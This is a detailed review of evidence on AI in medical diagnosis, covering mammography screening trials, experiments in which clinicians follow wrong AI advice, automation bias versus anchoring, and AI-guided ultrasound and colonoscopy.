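A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested selective automation of this kind on real patients. As Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms and the AI cleared the rest. Detection rose by 15 per cent, close to the German estimate, but recalls also rose by almost 15 per cent. Having AI clear the easy cases doesn't by itself reduce false alarms, because radiologists can still recall more women from the cases they read.

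AI can also sort women after radiologists have read their mammograms. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI. Researchers invited women whose mammograms radiologists had judged normal but whose AI risk scores were in the top 6.9 per cent, and randomly assigned them to have an MRI scan or not. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had the scan. Because both groups had high AI scores, the trial measured the benefit of MRI for women selected by AI, but did not test whether AI selects women better than another method would.

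*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which reviews research up to 2025, cautions that the randomised evidence for higher detection comes from one trial, in one country, with one AI system. A much larger trial under way in the UK will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether AI can replace the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

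### Whether the extra cancers matter

Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the woman. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to treatment she doesn't need. The concern is greatest for low-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so.

MASAI's results are partly reassuring. Screening found 68 in situ cancers with AI and 45 without it, but each group had only three low-grade in situ cancers in the milk ducts. Twelve of the 23 extra in situ cancers were high-grade and therefore likely to become invasive. The results for invasive cancers are less reassuring, since 33 of the 53 extra ones were of the lowest grade.

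In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel interprets the results as a sign of benefit because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, as would be expected from earlier detection. But slow-growing cancers are also often small and confined to the breast, so some of the extra cancers could be overdiagnosed.

PRAIM gives more reason for concern. In situ cancers rose by 68 per cent and made up more than half of the extra cancers, while the rise in invasive cancers was only 8 per cent and could have been due to chance.

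In MASAI, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, including interval cancers. Because women were assigned at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Chance may explain some of the 65 extra cases. Others are probably cancers that the control group's next mammograms would reveal, and some may be cancers that would otherwise never have been found. If most were found earlier than they would have been without AI, the AI group should have fewer cancers at later screening rounds. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

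### When the suggestions are wrong

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment that seems to contradict the good results from screening. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results.

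| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. In their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies cite the experiment as one reason to doubt that a person and an AI will catch each other's mistakes.

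The drop probably overstates the harm to patients. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without a suggestion. A BI-RADS rating can also be wrong without changing whether a woman is recalled.

Still, the effect is large, and it could occur in a programme like MASAI without spoiling the overall result. One reason is that overall accuracy depends on how often the advice is wrong. In the experiment, 30 per cent of the later suggestions were wrong, so the inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy on those 40 images works out at about 62 per cent. If only 1 per cent had been wrong and the radiologists had been just as easily misled, their accuracy would have been 79 per cent. An AI that is rarely wrong can improve results on average even if people accept most of its wrong suggestions.

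In screening, an average like this could hide a serious problem, because cancers are so rare that a programme could miss many of them and still be right about more than 99 per cent of women. If low scores had often led MASAI's radiologists to dismiss visible cancers, though, interval cancers should have risen, and there was no sign that they did. A few of the 82 interval cancers may still have been dismissed in this way, offset by cancers that radiologists would have missed without the AI.

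The radiologists in MASAI also had more protection against relying too much on the AI. They looked at the images before seeing the AI's marks, and two of them read each mammogram that was most likely to show cancer. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience, and nobody with less than two years' experience could read alone. A programme that let beginners read mammograms alone might get results closer to those of Dratsch and colleagues.

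The protection could also weaken with time. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of the AI's safety could lead radiologists to rely on it too much. The increase in detection grew from 20 per cent after 80,000 women to 29 per cent by the end of the trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest this may be because radiologists learned to use the AI and came to trust it more. The same trust would make a wrong score more dangerous, for example if a software update or a new X-ray machine changed how the AI scored images. When researchers ran Google's system on current cases at 12 British sites, the scores had shifted enough that they had to reset the cut-off.

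### What the radiologist knows about the woman

In these programmes the radiologist examines images of a woman's breasts without seeing her in person. Radiologists learn through training to recognise false alarms by eye, but they do so from the same images that the AI receives, so the skill doesn't require being in the room with her.

The AI in MASAI was not given the symptoms that women had noticed themselves. Radiologists could recall a woman because she had reported a symptom, such as a lump, if they couldn't safely call her mammogram normal. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, symptoms were the reason for only 3 per cent of recalls at a score of 10, but for 26 per cent (114 of 440) at lower scores, where the AI had found little. Screening found only 36 cancers at the lower scores, so at least two-thirds of the 114 women recalled for symptoms did not have cancer.

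Once a reported lump is in the notes, it is contextual information that a programme could give to the AI, but someone has to feel the lump first. If a programme lets AI clear low-risk mammograms without a human reading them, as the Spanish one did, it needs another way to make sure that someone acts on what a woman has reported.

The radiologist also remains responsible. Lång and colleagues argue that leaving the final decision to a person meets existing legal requirements, whereas the legal position of an AI that reads alone is uncertain. People need to be physically present mainly before and after the images are read. A radiographer has to position the breast properly, or the image may be too poor to use, and a woman who is recalled may need an ultrasound or a biopsy.

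## Doctors given wrong advice by AI

The software in the breast screening trials worked well throughout, so those trials can't show what happens when an AI malfunctions. Hospitals rely on the doctors using an AI to notice when it malfunctions. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they would.

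### An AI that got steadily worse

The 48 German-speaking participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident doctors and 11 experienced doctors. Each listened through headphones to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. Participants were told that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in testing, but the researchers had edited its answers so that they became less accurate over four blocks of ten recordings.

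| Block | AI's accuracy | Normal hearts it called abnormal | Abnormal hearts it called normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In the third block the AI labelled three of the five normal hearts and three of the five abnormal hearts as abnormal, so its advice carried no information. In the fourth block it was wrong every time. The researchers added another clue to that block by showing a picture of the sound from a different recording. Someone who realised the AI was always wrong could have scored 100 per cent by answering the opposite of its advice.

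Hardly any participants realised that the AI had become less reliable. Their accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last, where guessing would have given 50 per cent. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5 per cent) mentioned the change. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18.

The participants with AI did not beat both the AI and unaided people in any block. In the first block, they scored 81 per cent and the AI scored 90. In the other three, they did better than the AI, so they must have rejected some of its wrong answers, but they did worse than people without it. The unaided figure comes from the half of the participants who gave their own answer before each piece of advice. Those first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the decline.

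Those participants did lose confidence in their first answers as the AI got worse, even though the answers were as good as before. Their trust in the AI also fell, but more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI's.

Trusting the AI would have been reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time and makes errors independently of the AI. If the AI really is 96 per cent accurate, the two will disagree on about two recordings in ten, and the AI will be right in six out of seven disagreements. If its accuracy drops to 60 per cent, they will disagree on about four in ten, and the doctor will be right in nearly three-quarters of those. The rise in disagreements is the doctor's best clue that the AI has become less accurate, but it is easy to miss in a busy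 clinic. A hospital that counted disagreements across all its doctors would see the change much sooner. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to detect such shifts.

But by the last block, this doctor would have disagreed with the AI on about eight in ten recordings. It is harder to explain why so few people noticed that.

### Why answering first did not help

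Half the participants answered before seeing the AI's advice because the researchers were testing cognitive forcing. Someone who sees the AI's answer at the start may look only for evidence that fits it. Having to commit to an answer first makes them examine the case, form a hypothesis and look for evidence themselves. They can then use the AI's advice to revise their judgement.

The best-known evidence for cognitive forcing is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In an experiment with 199 people, it compared three forms of cognitive forcing with two simpler designs that explained the AI's advice. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did. However, participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which is a problem if busy professionals are to adopt them.

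In the heart-sound experiment, the 24 people who answered before seeing the AI's advice were no more accurate overall than the 24 who saw the advice first. In the last block they were less accurate, at 52 per cent against 65. That gap may well be due to chance. Based on the spread of scores that Schlicker and colleagues report, a gap at least as large would arise about 9 per cent of the time if the two methods were equally good. The result is therefore weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm, and groups of 24 are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

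Still, the failure is surprising, because clinicians in the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed also answered first, and their main fault was sticking to wrong answers when the AI was right. One difference may be confidence. Nearly half of Schlicker's participants had no professional experience, and on average they rated their skill at listening to hearts at 3 out of 5. Answering first may do little to protect people from wrong advice if they aren't sure of their answer.

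Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to hospitals. The study found no effect of experience, but it included only 11 experienced doctors and could have missed one. The blocks always came in the same order, and few real systems would go from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases. Because the pictures in the last block were mismatched, we can't tell how much of the damage there came from the AI's advice and how much from confusion. Participants also had no patient in front of them. A doctor in a clinic can see that someone is breathless or has swollen ankles, and might then doubt an AI that calls the heart normal.

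Cognitive forcing might help doctors keep their skills even if it doesn't improve their accuracy, because they keep practising making judgements unaided. Schlicker and colleagues raise this possibility and note that cognitive forcing would take extra time.

### Doctors who could see the results

In the heart-sound procedure, participants never learned the right answer. Doctors might be better at catching a faulty AI if they could see what happened to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments in which a total of 223 doctors could see these outcomes.

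Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as not very sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. Recovery did not depend on the label in either experiment. In the first, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent recovered with or without it.

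At the end, the doctors rated from 0 to 100 how effective the drug was for each group. The correct rating is the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Label | Share given the drug | Average rating | Right rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
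| Drug useless | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors' own choices helped to hide the error. Going by the averages in the first experiment, a doctor would treat about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and see 19 of the 30 recover, but would treat only 17 of the others and see 14 of that whole group recover. The labels therefore appear to be right unless the doctor compares only the treated patients in each group. Of the patients with the less promising label, 44 per cent went without a drug that would have helped them just as much.

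That explanation doesn't work for the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often. A typical doctor there left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and could have noticed that they did as well as the treated ones. But the AI is only partly to blame for this mistake. Even without an AI, people often come to believe in a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway. The labels can account for the gap of about 20 points between the two groups.

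Vinas and colleagues told the doctors nothing about how the AI worked or whether anyone had tested it, and they concede that most of the doctors probably assumed it had been validated. Doctors are also trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. They might have been more sceptical if they had been told the AI was experimental. In this experiment, neither the doctors' attitudes to AI in general nor their opinions of this AI's reliability significantly affected how they used the drug.

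### Trained doctors, surgeons and pathologists

One possible remedy is to train doctors in the weaknesses of AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

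Doctors whose AI recommendations had planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for doctors whose recommendations had none. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 points (95 per cent interval 8.3 to 19.7), averaged over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

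In the trial, 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors from wrong AI advice, even when they were free to ignore it. The training may still have helped, but the trial could not measure this because no untrained doctors took part. Advice from a chatbot may also be harder to resist than a label on a screen. Sánchez thinks it plausible that fluent, assured prose conveys more confidence than the content deserves, but found no study that tested this directly.

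In an experiment by Morais and colleagues, published in *Surgical Endoscopy*, 19 surgeons looked at 20 still frames from robotic gall bladder operations, with mock AI overlays suggesting where to cut. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a newsletter for surgeons, reports that the surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6 per cent) and 76.9 per cent of the right ones. Overall, they made the right choice 65.4 per cent of the time. These percentages imply that about 69 per cent of the suggestions were right, so the surgeons would have been right slightly more often if they had accepted every one.

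Real software has had better results in a similar task. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, surgeons planned cuts for stomach operations with and without an AI that recognises anatomy. Three expert surgeons rated the planned lines, and the odds of an unsafe line were about a quarter as high with the AI (odds ratio 0.25, interval 0.15 to 0.41). Both results can be true because, as with the mammograms, a tool that is usually right can help on average even if surgeons accept most of its mistakes.

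*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these experiments. In it, 28 experts, nearly all pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task with predictions from a real AI, which was highly accurate on only about half the images. The estimate matters because one kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. Below that, the test may miss a mutation and mislead the doctor who chooses the treatment.

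The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, cutting the typical error from about 14 percentage points to 12. It did less well on the practical question of whether a sample was above or below 25 per cent. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7 per cent), an expert followed the AI's advice and changed a right answer to a wrong one, while in 29 the advice corrected a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier medical studies in which between 6 and 11 per cent of consultations overturned a correct judgement.

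Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. There were 19 such reversals with the countdown and 19 without, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it, compared with 19 points without. With so few cases, this difference could be due to chance. More experienced experts adjusted their estimates less towards the AI's figure.

The figures of 61 per cent for surgeons and 7 per cent for pathologists measure different things, so they do not show that surgeons are far more gullible.

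| Experiment | Participants | What the main figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 doctors and final-year students | Accuracy with AI: 81% in the first block, 58% in the last |
| Vinas and colleagues | 223 doctors | Rated benefit of a drug: 19 to 20 points higher for patients with the better label |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 doctors trained in AI | Diagnostic score: 73% with planted errors, 85% without |
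| Morais and colleagues | 19 surgeons | Share of wrong suggestions accepted: 61% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Share of all consultations that overturned a correct judgement: 7% |

The surgeons' figure covers only cases in which the AI was wrong, whereas the pathologists' 7 per cent is a share of all consultations. In many of those consultations, the AI was right or the expert's first judgement was already wrong, so bad advice could not have overturned a correct judgement. The pathologists' figure would be higher if it excluded those cases.

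### What counts as automation bias

Researchers often describe results like these as automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter, or hears one from a senior colleague, will also make more mistakes. The term "automation bias" only makes sense if wrong advice from a machine has some effect that wrong advice in a letter would not.

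Qazi and colleagues compared wrong AI advice with right AI advice, so their experiment shows that the content of the advice matters, but not that its source does. The same is true of the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Vinas and colleagues had run an earlier version of their study on members of the public, without explicitly saying that the labels came from an AI, and the labels misled people in the same way. The participants were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that any official-looking label might have had the same effect.

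A doctor and an AI can also make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measures how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctor could see the suggestions in only some of them.

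When doctors could see the AI's leading suggestion and it was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 per cent of cases, after adjustment. When the suggestion was hidden, they still gave the same wrong diagnosis in 38.8 per cent. So roughly two-thirds of these matches would have happened without the advice. The 17-point difference could be due to over-reliance or chance (*p* = 0.09). Seeing the advice also made doctors more likely to include the right diagnosis among their top three, from 62.3 per cent of consultations without it to 74.6 per cent with it. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the AI.

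The pathology study has a related weakness. Experts often disagree about the percentage of tumour cells, and the same expert may well estimate 23 per cent at first and 27 per cent two weeks later. Some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary variation that happened to be in the AI's direction. A comparison group that made both estimates without AI would have shown how many.

People tend to shift their judgement towards a number or idea they have just seen, even when they know it is irrelevant. This is called anchoring. In the pathology study, experts' final estimates gave a weight of 0.44 to the AI's figure and 0.55 to their own earlier figure. Suppose an expert correctly estimates 20 per cent for a sample and the AI's estimate is 40. If the expert moves halfway, to 30, the new estimate crosses the 25 per cent line. This counts as automation bias in the study, though the expert has not simply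 accepted the AI's answer.

Moving halfway towards an adviser's answer is reasonable if the adviser is as good as oneself and has independent evidence. Agarwal and colleagues found that one of the mistakes radiologists made was moving too little towards the AI. In the pathology study, the experts also moved towards the AI's poor predictions, though less far, which suggests a bias.

To separate these explanations, an experiment would need four groups of doctors who judge the same cases. The percentages here are invented.

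| What the group sees | Share who give a particular wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No advice | 20% |
| The wrong answer, described as picked at random | 25% |
| The wrong answer, from a colleague who is right 90% of the time | 45% |
| The wrong answer, from an AI that is right 90% of the time | 52% |

With these numbers, 20 per cent of doctors would have made the mistake without advice. A random answer deserves no weight, so the 5 points it adds are due to anchoring. Another 20 points come from trusting a source with a good record, which is the effect Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have in mind. Only the last 7 points depend on the adviser being a machine. The colleague and the AI must have the same stated accuracy, or the comparison would measure the difference in their reputations instead.

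The studies by Schlicker, Vinas, Qazi and Rosbach and their colleagues show over-reliance to varying degrees, but none included a group that got the same wrong advice from a person, so it is unclear how much of the over-reliance automation bias explains. The heart-sound experiment offers one hint about anchoring. If people are influenced most by what they see first, those who saw the AI's advice before they heard the heart should have done worst, but they did not.

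Automation bias also includes people no longer looking for evidence themselves. Researchers could measure this directly by recording what people check. For example, participants in the heart-sound experiment could replay each recording as often as they liked, so fewer replays after the AI had given its opinion would be a sign of automation bias.

Wrong advice does the patient the same harm whether it comes from AI or a colleague, but the best remedy depends on whether doctors believe AI more readily. If they do, it makes sense to warn them about AI. If they are just as ready to believe a trusted colleague, such warnings leave most of the problem unsolved, and it would be better to teach doctors to check any second opinion against the evidence. Designers have also tried remedies that don't depend on the answer, such as nudges and planted errors.

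### Advice that doctors never asked for

A wrong answer from an AI can only mislead a doctor who uses the AI. In the British TRICORDER trial, most of the general practices given an AI stethoscope stopped using it or rarely used it. The stethoscope's AI looks for heart failure, irregular heart rhythms and valve disease. Researchers at Imperial College London ran the trial, which involved 205 practices with more than 1.5 million registered patients.

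According to Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026), doctors carried out nearly 13,000 examinations with the device in a year, but the trial found no significant overall rise in diagnoses of heart failure. Patients examined with it were nearly twice as likely to be newly diagnosed with heart failure as patients who were not, and three times as likely to be newly diagnosed with an irregular heart rhythm. The researchers take this as a sign of what the stethoscope could achieve with regular use. That may be too optimistic, because doctors presumably used it when they already suspected heart trouble, and those patients would have had more diagnoses anyway.

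The result looks like large-scale under-reliance, but distrust does not seem to have been the main cause. Mihir Kelshiker, one of the trial's leaders, told Health Tech World that some practices used the device less over time because it added steps to each appointment and did not connect well with their electronic records.

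## Ultrasound and colonoscopy, where a hand steers what the AI sees

In most of the experiments so far, the person and the AI examined a finished X-ray, mammogram or recording. In ultrasound and colonoscopy, someone has to produce the image by hand, with the patient in front of them, and the AI can analyse only what that person brings into view.

An ultrasound probe sends sound into the body and uses the echoes to build a picture of one thin slice. Tilting the probe by a few degrees shows a different slice. Ribs and air in the lungs block the sound, and pressing too hard squashes the tissue underneath. *Evaluation of Operator Variability and Validation of an AI-Assisted α-Angle Measurement System* lists the probe's angle, position and pressure among the reasons even experienced examiners get different measurements from an infant's hip.

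A colonoscope is a flexible tube with a camera at its tip. The doctor, called an endoscopist, pushes it to the far end of the large bowel and then slowly withdraws it while looking for polyps, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. A polyp stays hidden if it sits behind a fold the endoscopist doesn't check, or if the camera passes it too quickly.

### Guiding a beginner's hand

A heart ultrasound normally requires a trained sonographer, who captures a series of standard views from different points on the chest. Guidance software is meant to let a beginner capture these views. American regulators authorised the first such product, Caption Guidance, in 2020 (Elnaeem, 2026, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*). It displays instructions for moving the probe and a meter of image quality, and it records a clip automatically when the image is good enough.

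Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) tested a newer system called HeartFocus in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*. Once the software recognises part of the heart, it draws an oval for the probe's current position and a white arrow for the target position. The user moves the probe until the two line up, then holds still while the software records. If the image never becomes good enough, the user can save the best clip so far.

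The two main studies of these systems had similar designs. In the pivotal American study of Caption Guidance, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience took a short training course and then scanned 240 patients in total. A panel of experts judged whether the scans were good enough to answer particular questions about the heart. Trost and colleagues also had eight nurses scan 240 patients, in New York and Bordeaux, after half a day of training and practice on up to nine patients. Experts scanned the same patients without AI, and five cardiologists assessed all the scans without knowing who had made them.

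| What the scan had to show | American study: nurses with AI | 2025 study: nurses with AI | 2025 study: experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and function of the left ventricle, and any fluid around the heart | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Size of the right ventricle | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Tricuspid valve | 83.3% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Size of the large vein that enters the heart from below | 57.5% | 78.3% | 98.3% |

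The nurses did almost as well as experts on the main questions, but clearly worse on the vein. These percentages measure whether a cardiologist could use the scan, not whether patients got the right diagnosis. Neither study had a group of nurses scanning without AI, so the results don't show how much the guidance contributed. Some of the researchers who tested HeartFocus work for the company that makes it.

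Results were much worse in rural Australia. In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, by Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026), six nurses, two doctors and two Aboriginal health workers scanned 181 people using software from the maker of Caption Guidance. They got images good enough for diagnosis from beside the breastbone in 72 per cent of people, and from the tip of the heart in 55 per cent. Only 81 people (45 per cent) had good enough images from both positions.

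Part of the gap comes from how the studies measured success. A cardiologist may be able to judge the size of the left ventricle from one good view, even if several others failed, but Wright and colleagues required at least half the views from each position to be good. This can't explain the whole gap, because when Trost and colleagues graded each view separately, the nurses' worst view from the tip of the heart was still good enough in 82.5 per cent of patients.

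Practice may explain more, since each nurse in the 2025 study scanned 30 patients at a large hospital, whereas many of the rural scans came from people who had done fewer than 20. A user's scans were more likely to be complete from the eleventh onwards, but doctors made 61 per cent of all the scans, so the effects of experience and profession are hard to separate. When Wright and colleagues allowed for differences between individual users, neither experience nor profession had a clear effect. They conclude that guided scanning currently suits occasional use when no sonographer is available.

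Beginners may also need to know which way to move the probe, not just whether the picture is good. Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit*, tested software that labelled organs and graded the image but gave no instructions for moving the probe. Fourteen beginners and ten trainee doctors with more experience looked for the part of the abdomen where blood often collects after an injury. The software did not improve their images, and it raised the median time from 53 to 85 seconds for the beginners and from 28 to 44 seconds for the experienced trainees.

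Lenning and colleagues suggest that the beginners lacked the skill to act on a poor grade, while the experienced trainees had little room to improve. The study was small, and each person scanned only three volunteers with the software. In an earlier randomised study of the same part of the abdomen, *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices*, 30 beginners performed ten scans each. Those who saw a grade for their images produced acceptable images 84 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for those who saw no grade. They also took longer, mostly in the first few scans. A grade may therefore help beginners who have time to learn how each movement changes the picture, but not those who have to get a scan right on the first attempt.

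### One AI in different hands

Edström and colleagues tested how much an AI's accuracy depends on the person holding the probe. Li and Wang (2026) describe the study in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*. Twenty operators scanned the same five patients, who had thyroid lumps, using software called S-Detect. The software's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent depending on the operator. Seeing its output did not help the operators decide whom to send for a biopsy. They were right 69.8 per cent of the time before seeing it and 69.2 per cent afterwards.

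Because the patients and the software were the same, the differences must have come from the scanning, including which view and region the operator chose for the AI to analyse. But the range doesn't show that some operators were consistently better than others. Each operator scanned only five patients, so 40 per cent is two right answers and 100 per cent is five. If every operator had the same 75 per cent chance with each patient of capturing an image the AI would classify correctly, about one in ten would still get two or fewer right answers, and about one in four would get all five. To separate skill from luck, each operator would have to scan many more patients, or the same ones several times.

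Either way, the result matters to a hospital that buys such software, because an accuracy figure based on stored images that experts selected reflects those experts' scanning as well as the AI, and may differ when someone else holds the probe.

Some evidence suggests that people can learn to get better results from the same AI. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted evaluation of cardiac function by oncology staff in chemotherapy patients*, four people used a handheld device that automatically calculates how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The correlation between the nurse's results and the reference measurements rose from 0.25 for the first half of the patients to 0.85 for the second half (1 would be a perfect match). The cardiologist's rose from 0.78 to 0.92. Practice is the likely reason, though correlations also rise when patients differ more from one another, and the nurse's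 figures come from 61 patients.

### Where the judgement lies

Guided ultrasound comes close to reversing the usual proposal, in which the machine perceives and the person judges. The software works out where the probe should go and when the picture is good enough, the nurse moves the probe, and a cardiologist interprets the images later. The nurse still contributes manual skill, but much of the judgement about the image has moved into the software.

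In Trost and colleagues' study, 99.7 per cent of the clips that HeartFocus recorded automatically were of diagnostic quality, compared with 40.5 per cent of those the nurses recorded by hand. The comparison is unfair to the nurses, who presumably recorded by hand mostly when a patient was hard to scan and the software had found nothing good enough. Still, the high success rate depended largely on the software deciding when to record.

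The software can't keep the probe in contact with the skin, ask the patient to roll over or hold their breath, or notice if the pressure hurts, so the nurse still has to. Wright and colleagues' training course covered the patient's position and breathing for this reason. The rural results suggest that a day or so of training doesn't always teach these physical skills well enough.

Elnaeem describes sonography as a craft of real-time judgement, in which the sonographer keeps deciding what to display, how to improve the picture and what to measure. A sonographer who glimpses something odd at the edge of the picture can turn the probe to look at it, whereas a beginner guided by AI works through a fixed list of views and may not recognise anything odd. Current systems also don't guide the Doppler measurements that show how blood flows through the heart valves. Wright and colleagues therefore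 suggest using guided scans to decide who needs a full one. A trained sonographer would then do the open-ended search, but only for patients whose problem shows up in the standard views.

### What AI adds to colonoscopy

In colonoscopy, the endoscopist steers the camera while AI software analyses the video. When the software detects a possible polyp, it draws a box around it on the screen, and the endoscopist decides whether it is real and whether to remove it. Endoscopists miss 20 to 26 per cent of adenomas, the most common type of precancerous polyp, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*. Small and flat ones are especially easy to miss. The software can draw attention to a polyp that the endoscopist overlooks on the screen, but only if the steering has brought that polyp into the camera's view.

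Researchers usually measure performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 randomised trials covering 38,986 patients. The detection rate was 26 per cent higher with a system called ENDO-AID than without AI (95 per cent interval 14 to 40), and 15 per cent higher with one called GI Genius (8 to 22). Those gains would raise a detection rate of 30 per cent to about 38 per cent with ENDO-AID and 35 per cent with GI Genius.

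This is strong evidence of augmentation, but most of the extra adenomas are tiny and unlikely to become dangerous. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial at centres that already found many adenomas, AI increased the number found per colonoscopy. The increase was mainly in the smallest adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, was similar with and without AI. Junior endoscopists benefited measurably from using AI.

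The extra detection also has drawbacks. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that endoscopists using AI remove 11 to 39 per cent more polyps that were never going to become cancer. Each removal carries a small risk, and each polyp needs a laboratory examination. The AI adds less than a minute to the withdrawal. No randomised trial has yet shown that using AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. The link between high detection rates and fewer cancers comes from comparing endoscopists who worked without AI. Those with high rates may also have been better at finding dangerous polyps, so the link may not apply when AI raises the rate by finding more tiny ones.

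### Endoscopists who used advice well

After finding a polyp, the endoscopist has to judge what kind it is, and AI can advise on that too. In a 2022 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues in *Scientific Reports*, 21 endoscopists classified polyps in 504 video clips from real colonoscopies, with and without an AI's opinion. They used the advice better than the surgeons who accepted most of the wrong overlays. The AI's advice multiplied the odds that they would give its answer by about 3.5 when it was right and by about 1.9 when it was wrong. The endoscopists and the AI together did better than either alone.

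Reverberi and colleagues found that the endoscopists weighed their own opinion against the AI's according to how reliable each seemed in that case, much as an ideal reader would. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, showed correlation neglect, meaning that they treated their own assessment and the AI's as independent evidence even though the two were correlated.

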